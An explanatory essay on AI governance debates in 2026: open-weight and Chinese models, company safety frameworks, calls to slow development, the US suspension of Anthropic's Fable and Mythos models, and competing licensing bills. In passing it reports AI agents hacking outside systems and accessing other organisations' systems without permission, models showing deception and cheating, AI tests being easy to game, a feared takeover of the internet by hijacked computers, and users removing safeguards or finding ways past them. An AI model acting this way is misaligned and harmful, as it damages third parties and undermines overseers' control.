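Part of the argument about Chinese models is over distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but most frontier developers forbid rivals to distil theirs.

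Two days before the letter, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3, and of switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in breach of export controls. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he considered legitimate distillation fair but covert theft unfair. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations and replied that Kratsios had shown no evidence of distillation.

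The letter's signatories defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying. Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American models.

If Amodei is right, stopping large-scale copying would slow the arrival of strong open models from China. But if Chinese developers can make most of the same progress alone, those models will keep coming, and American restrictions on open weights would mainly affect Americans. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, makes the second argument. It also mentions that Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to respond to July's break-in by agents running on a closed OpenAI model.

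Chinese models have weaknesses, however. A contributor to Just Security, who favours testing and restricting them, notes that one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk test, make a broader case for living with widely available AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies.

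In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI models would fail. They see no bottleneck for AI as firm as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons, and they note that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. To keep those capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. The US government tried to control encryption software in a similar way in the 1990s and put a programmer under criminal investigation. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

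Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to hurt, an approach they call resilience. Resilience against hacking means paying people to find software flaws, fixing them faster and giving hospitals and power companies AI-assisted security tests. Resilience against biological attacks means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

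They admit that resilience takes money and coordination, and that the American government has been bad at providing either. Their argument is much weaker if that continues, because resilience protects a hospital only if someone helps to secure it.

This view differs from pure accelerationism, which favours building AI as fast as possible with as few rules as possible. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it well. Accelerationists usually count on better AI to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think AI could speed up drug discovery and still leave patients waiting years for clinical trials, so they want to reform the trials as well. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency rules and audits for AI companies, which many accelerationists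 oppose.

They expect capable models to stay widely available and want society to prepare for that. They don't treat openness as a principle, so someone who wished nobody had ever published a model could agree with them.

Supporters of a ban disagree with supporters of open release mainly about superintelligence. DNA screening can stop a malicious person with a laptop, but it would do little against an AI that could outwit everyone trying to contain it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. People who think it is possible and could come soon have much less reason to rely on resilience.

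### What if users remove the safeguards?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train an open model to stop refusing. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 notes that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick questions well. Sometimes users don't need to bypass them, as TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when British and American officials tested it.

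Defenders of openness reply that people can misuse closed models too, since users trick them into answering harmful requests and thieves could steal their weights. They are right, but a closed model's developer can watch for misuse, ban the user and fix the flaw.

Better engineering may narrow the difference. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive further training. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes this approach as promising but flawed. Amodei also sees promise in new training methods for making open models safer. Until such methods work reliably, developers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards from any model they release openly.

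Helen Toner gives another reply in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks strict control of access would be ineffective and would damage freedom, but that advocates of openness need to do more than object to it. She wants governments to use what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to everyone. CAISI's results suggest these buffers can last only months, since GLM-5.2 came out about four months after the closed model it resembled in hacking and about six months after the one it resembled overall.

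A software company can fix a lot of flaws in four months. Amodei thinks biology is harder, because AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, governments need to prepare before a dangerous capability appears. Nobody has yet shown that an open model can enable an amateur to make such a weapon, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

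*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the results of safety assessments determine how openly a developer may release each model. That would keep weaker models open while holding back the most dangerous. But it would also give someone the power to decide which models are too dangerous to release openly, and many people favour openness because they don't want anyone to have that power.

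### Principle and business strategy

Some people would publish model weights even at a loss, because they think the public should be able to inspect and own an important technology. Companies often have commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers. Firms that build products on AI want cheaper models. Chinese developers use open releases to compete with better-known American rivals, and one of them, Moonshot, also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own computers.

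The July letter suited all of these interests because it asked nobody to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed. It defended the freedom to release weights, which is a weaker position than the release camp's view that developers should release even very capable models.

Anthropic has interests too, since a crackdown on distillation would protect its products from cheaper imitations. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which would also have protected Anthropic from competition.

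A chip company with a commercial interest in open models can still be right about competition, but such interests affect how far the public can rely on open models as a check on concentrated power. A company that releases models because doing so is profitable can stop when the profit ends. Its users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall behind within months unless someone else paid to train better ones.

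## Why do others trust the companies to manage the risk?

People who want to leave AI safety mainly to the developers point mostly to the companies' inside knowledge and self-interest, so they don't have to think that companies are selfless.

### The case for self-regulation

A developer's engineers work on a model for months and see failures that the public never hears about. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving outside evaluators the access of an employee because it wants them to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. A regulator would face the same gap in understanding at every company it supervised.

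Some people would also rather rely on company rules because laws go out of date quickly, while a safety team can rewrite its company's rules in a week. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that in four years, models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei wants legislators to act faster, but in January 2026 he warned that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater", wasting time without making anyone safer. Glenn Lockwood, who quotes the warning in his notes on Amodei's essay, is less hopeful about relying on companies. He sees little financial incentive for them to slow down and thinks the careful ones can't contain the danger alone.

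Reputation and lawsuits are supposed to give companies a reason to be careful. A company whose model hacks a hospital can lose customers, staff and court cases. The threat of such losses protects much better against ordinary accidents than against catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. If the release would earn it $2 billion, going ahead makes commercial sense even though it is very bad for everyone else.

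Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a careful company can get its rivals to improve their safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Some of the history fits his argument, since Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

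### How a safety framework works

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight non-binding promises to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers went further and agreed to state in advance which risks they would find intolerable. The documents that came out of this are called frontier safety frameworks. In each, a company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and promises safeguards if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the version it published in April 2025 works like this:

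1. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A capability is "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model, and experts look harder at any result that comes near a threshold.
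3. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, such as filters that block requests for help with a dangerous virus. A model that reaches Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a committee of its board can reverse it.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote at any step. Its leaders may also relax the requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards. They would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep OpenAI's protections stronger than the rival's. This is the opposite of the race to the top, because one careless company could lead a careful one to lower its standards.

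OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and the April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it gave up its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but it means Anthropic kept the promise only until doing so looked like a competitive disadvantage.

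*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal to solve this problem, would have developers stop together when tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause in that situation. But no framework binds one company to stop because of another's test results.

The companies' safety frameworks also depend on their tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. If a company's tests miss a dangerous capability, it can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model.

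Since January 2026, a Californian law has required large developers to publish a framework for managing risk and follow it, but the companies still write the frameworks themselves.

### Have the companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide to compare sixteen companies' public disclosures with the eight promises of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, but outsiders would have little reason to rely on a promise they couldn't check.

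The frameworks do worse. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries where failures kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. This counts against the idea of a race to the top, because copying from a rival's published document is about the easiest step in such a race, and the companies hadn't done so.

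The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic, and no company got more than a D for planning how to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has an interest in low grades, but independent experts did the grading.

The incidents of 2026 tested whether companies act on what they know. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents, and all three companies' disclosures count in their favour. But on 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside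 systems. The story broke during a product-launch speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, people at OpenAI had the inside knowledge that supporters of self-regulation count on, and executives overruled them.

### The employees' letter

By the summer of 2026, some of the companies' own staff doubted that any developer could manage the risk alone. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude wrote 80% of its code. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that a co-founder wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the first explicit call by a frontier lab for a globally coordinated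 way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its agents.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list saved that evening (akrolsmir, 2026) showed 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

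According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), the employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They believed that automated research might push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down on its own. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarises the request as preparing the means to slow down in case it ever became necessary.

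OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It expected the world to need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help develop the tools. This was an easy promise, because OpenAI would give up nothing until that point arrived. But more than a thousand people inside the industry had admitted in the letter that a company that sees danger ahead can't slow down, at least not alone. The admission is important because supporters of self-regulation usually assume that a company can.

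### The September call for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, quotes his post on X: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

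Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that he judged current models low-risk.

Four days later Amodei published his own call to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's runaway agents had shown what a group of badly aligned systems might do if it were more capable. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds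 of billions of dollars of damage.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show deception and cheating that researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

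1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

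The problem with step 2 is competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements Amodei had in mind for step 3. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

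The heads of rival companies answered the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also bring in evaluators (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). He later added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

The agreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast a company is moving but doesn't slow it down. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". That promise is very hard to check, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could have gone.

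Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Trump also dismissed a slowdown, but his reasons fall under the race position.

### Did the call serve the market leaders?

Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a public share sale. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told people to "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic" and called it regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quotes Sacks alongside Chinese analysts who agree with him. One of them, Liu Dian of Fudan University, argues that established companies can afford audits and safety tests, while newcomers would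 struggle to. The article also points out that Anthropic had bought enormous amounts of computing power and had not slowed its own work.

Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and is not neutral here, and its article promotes Chinese open models. But the point about costs is sound. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position is most attractive to whoever is ahead.

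In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming bad faith. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He notes that Anthropic was winning that competition, and argues that people who take Amodei's warnings seriously should stop entrusting him with so much power.

Some evidence points the other way. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Whether the charge of capture holds also depends on how a rule is written. Liu would be right if every developer had to pay for the same audits, but limits on only the few most capable models would restrict the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up.

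### Evaluators inside the building

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, companies should set up four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

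The outside auditor is the most important addition, because the earlier frameworks left every judgement to the company. In October, Anthropic began letting in a team of six evaluators from METR. They can publish their findings and Anthropic has no veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published AI Evaluator Forum's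 *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture seems to fail that condition, because in December 2025 it had announced a partnership to bring Claude to its corporate clients.

Even a fully independent evaluator can only report its findings. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could release it anyway and accept the embarrassment.

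### Should worried employees leave?

By early October, David Robinson had also resigned. He had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which tell the public how the company tested a model, and he called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Outsiders cannot easily verify Robinson's complaint, but few people were better placed to compare the company's safety work with its public account of it.

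On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for staying is that somebody has to run the tests and argue with executives, and if everyone who cares about safety leaves, the people who remain will do it worse. This is a good argument for staying if an employee can change decisions, but a bad one if their warnings are ignored and their presence mostly helps the company look careful. Coxon's post had about 104 million views within a day, probably more attention than he could have drawn to the same worry by staying.

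### Do these companies still hold the position?

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer argue for leaving the risk mainly to developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that government should be able to block dangerous models. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements. Both companies' proposals for the law are now closer to the trust-government position, although critics dispute how strict they are. Zuckerberg and Sacks are better examples of people who trust the companies.

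Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic and OpenAI are asking the public to trust them. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and for now Anthropic itself would make that judgement. The accord's signatories accepted that its measures might become law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

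## Why do others want government in control?

People who want government in control think someone outside the industry must be able to stop a release, because those who profit from a model bear only part of its risk.

### The argument from external harm

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the OpenAI safety exercise that led to July's break-in. It stood to gain nothing, and nobody asked whether it accepted the risk. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people who had no part in making it, such as smoke from a factory.

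Courts often deal with externalities by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and money can't compensate people who have died. For harm on that scale, supporters of government control want someone with no stake in the sale to weigh the risk beforehand. An evaluator inside a company can warn it about a risk, but only a public authority can make it act on the warning.

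AI can also benefit people outside the company that builds it. If a model helps chemists find a better antibiotic, most of the gain goes to patients. Voters blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but they rarely hear about a drug that nobody discovered, so officials may refuse permission too often. The risk of harm to outsiders is a good reason to have someone outside the company decide, but it doesn't determine how much risk they should accept.

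### Four ways to give government a say

The table compares four designs. A single law can combine several of them.

| Design | Who decides on a release | On what evidence | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | The company | Its own tests, which it must publish | It can contest a fine in court |
| Licensing | A regulator | Tests the company submits to show that the model is safe enough | Usually to the agency, then to a court |
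| Pre-release review | The company, or the government if the review is compulsory | The government's own tests | None needed if the review is voluntary |
| State ownership | Officials | The state's own tests, possibly secret | Little beyond the legislature and elections |

California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, according to KQED, to report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic welcomed it partly because companies could no longer quietly abandon their safety practices. They can still openly abandon a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did less than two months after the law took effect, when it dropped its promise to halt training.

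Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker has to show in trials that a medicine is safe and works, and an aircraft maker has to get a design certified before an airline can fly it. If the evidence is unclear, the product stays off the market. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would work this way. But AI has no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial, and a model is harder to test than a medicine because it can attempt almost any task.

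Some proposals would give the government only a veto over AI releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares Anthropic's June framework to aviation testing, because the government could block or reverse a release that failed testing. A plan OpenAI published eight days earlier would not let an outside evaluator block a release.

In a pre-release review, officials learn about a dangerous capability before the public does, which gives them time to warn hospitals and banks. If the review is voluntary, a company can ignore the result or decline to take part.

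Under state ownership, the government would build the most advanced models itself or take over the companies that do. This would remove the commercial pressure to release early, and it appeals to people who think superintelligence would be too powerful for any private owner. But the government would then be judging its own product, whereas outsiders can at least sue a private company or take their business elsewhere.

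### The European Union's AI Act

The main example of a broad AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. It also regulates general-purpose models directly. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can order them to withdraw it or fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. They can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts.

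The high-risk rules are closer to licensing, because a company has to show that its system meets certain requirements before selling it, though the company usually does the assessment itself.

The first of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July that the new dates are December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

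Opponents of regulation can reasonably say that the EU wrote rules nobody was ready to apply. Supporters can answer that the EU delayed those rules without repealing them, and that the rules for the most capable models have already applied since August 2025. But by August 2028 the Act will be four years old, and companies will have released many generations of systems since it was drafted.

### The American test of June 2026

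The United States has no comparable federal law, but in June 2026 its government took two models off the market anyway.

On 5 May, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, announced voluntary agreements with several developers to examine models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Some officials compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines. But the order Trump signed on 2 June expressly rules out an FDA-style system, as Tech Policy Press points out.

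Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models. A developer could ask whether its model was good enough at hacking to be covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose which other organisations got it first. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos went only to a few trusted organisations that defend software. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in America, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

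Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and their report prompted the order. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, while Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in the report. Outsiders had little information from the government to compare with Anthropic's own tests. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons for it.

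On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. DW reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic.

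Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to change that. A Harvard Law Review essay makes a similar objection. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but warned that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. One customer with staff in Canada sued.

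Opponents of licensing saw the June order as a sign of what officials would do with more power. Defenders could argue that it worked, since a company that had refused to act ended up with a better filter. But many supporters of regulation also disliked the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

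What happened in June is better evidence for writing a law than for avoiding one. The lack of a licensing law in America did not protect Anthropic, because officials used an older power instead. A new law would help only if it stopped them from using that power again.

### The Pentagon and the courts

Some observers suspected that the June order had more to do with a grudge against Anthropic than with hacking. The company was already in court against the Department of War (the Pentagon), whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new controls.

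Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how that dispute began. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In February Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March he formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

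Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim".

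The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a security risk and accepted the government's argument that the risk came partly from Anthropic's ability to influence its models. Because the cases involve different laws, both rulings can stand for now. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

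Anthropic's supporters conclude that a government willing to use a procurement law to punish a company would use a licence the same way. The Pentagon's defenders reply that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. That is an argument for government control, but an awkward one for people who want a strict regulator because they fear misuse of AI, since in this dispute the company wanted the limits and the government refused them.

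### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Congress already had a bill that would set up a clearer procedure. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced it on 23 July. Obernolte is a California Republican, and his main co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, is a Massachusetts Democrat.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation that had proved its independence from the AI industry. The organisation would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion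 of property damage. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon become outdated.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft also relies on outside evaluators, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that its threshold for blocking a model is nearly the same. But the two bills would work very differently in an emergency.

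Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid within days. Under both bills it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. What happens next depends on the bill:

- **FRONTIER Act:** The commerce secretary can suspend the model straight away, without notice if the danger is too close to allow it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this first order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a fresh finding. The developer can get a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
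- **Anthropic's draft:** The department has to persuade a federal court before it can block anything. The judge owes no deference to the department or the evaluator and must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The model could stay on sale in the meantime.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects objections to the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that evaluators would register with the government but need no licence, and that developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects such evaluators to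 compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position. In his June framework, Amodei wanted governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft would never let the Commerce Department set them. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). According to Stanciuc, the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

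Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days because of a letter, so it has some reason to want a judge involved. But the FRONTIER Act also addresses that fear. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could repeat the June order only by giving a different reason.

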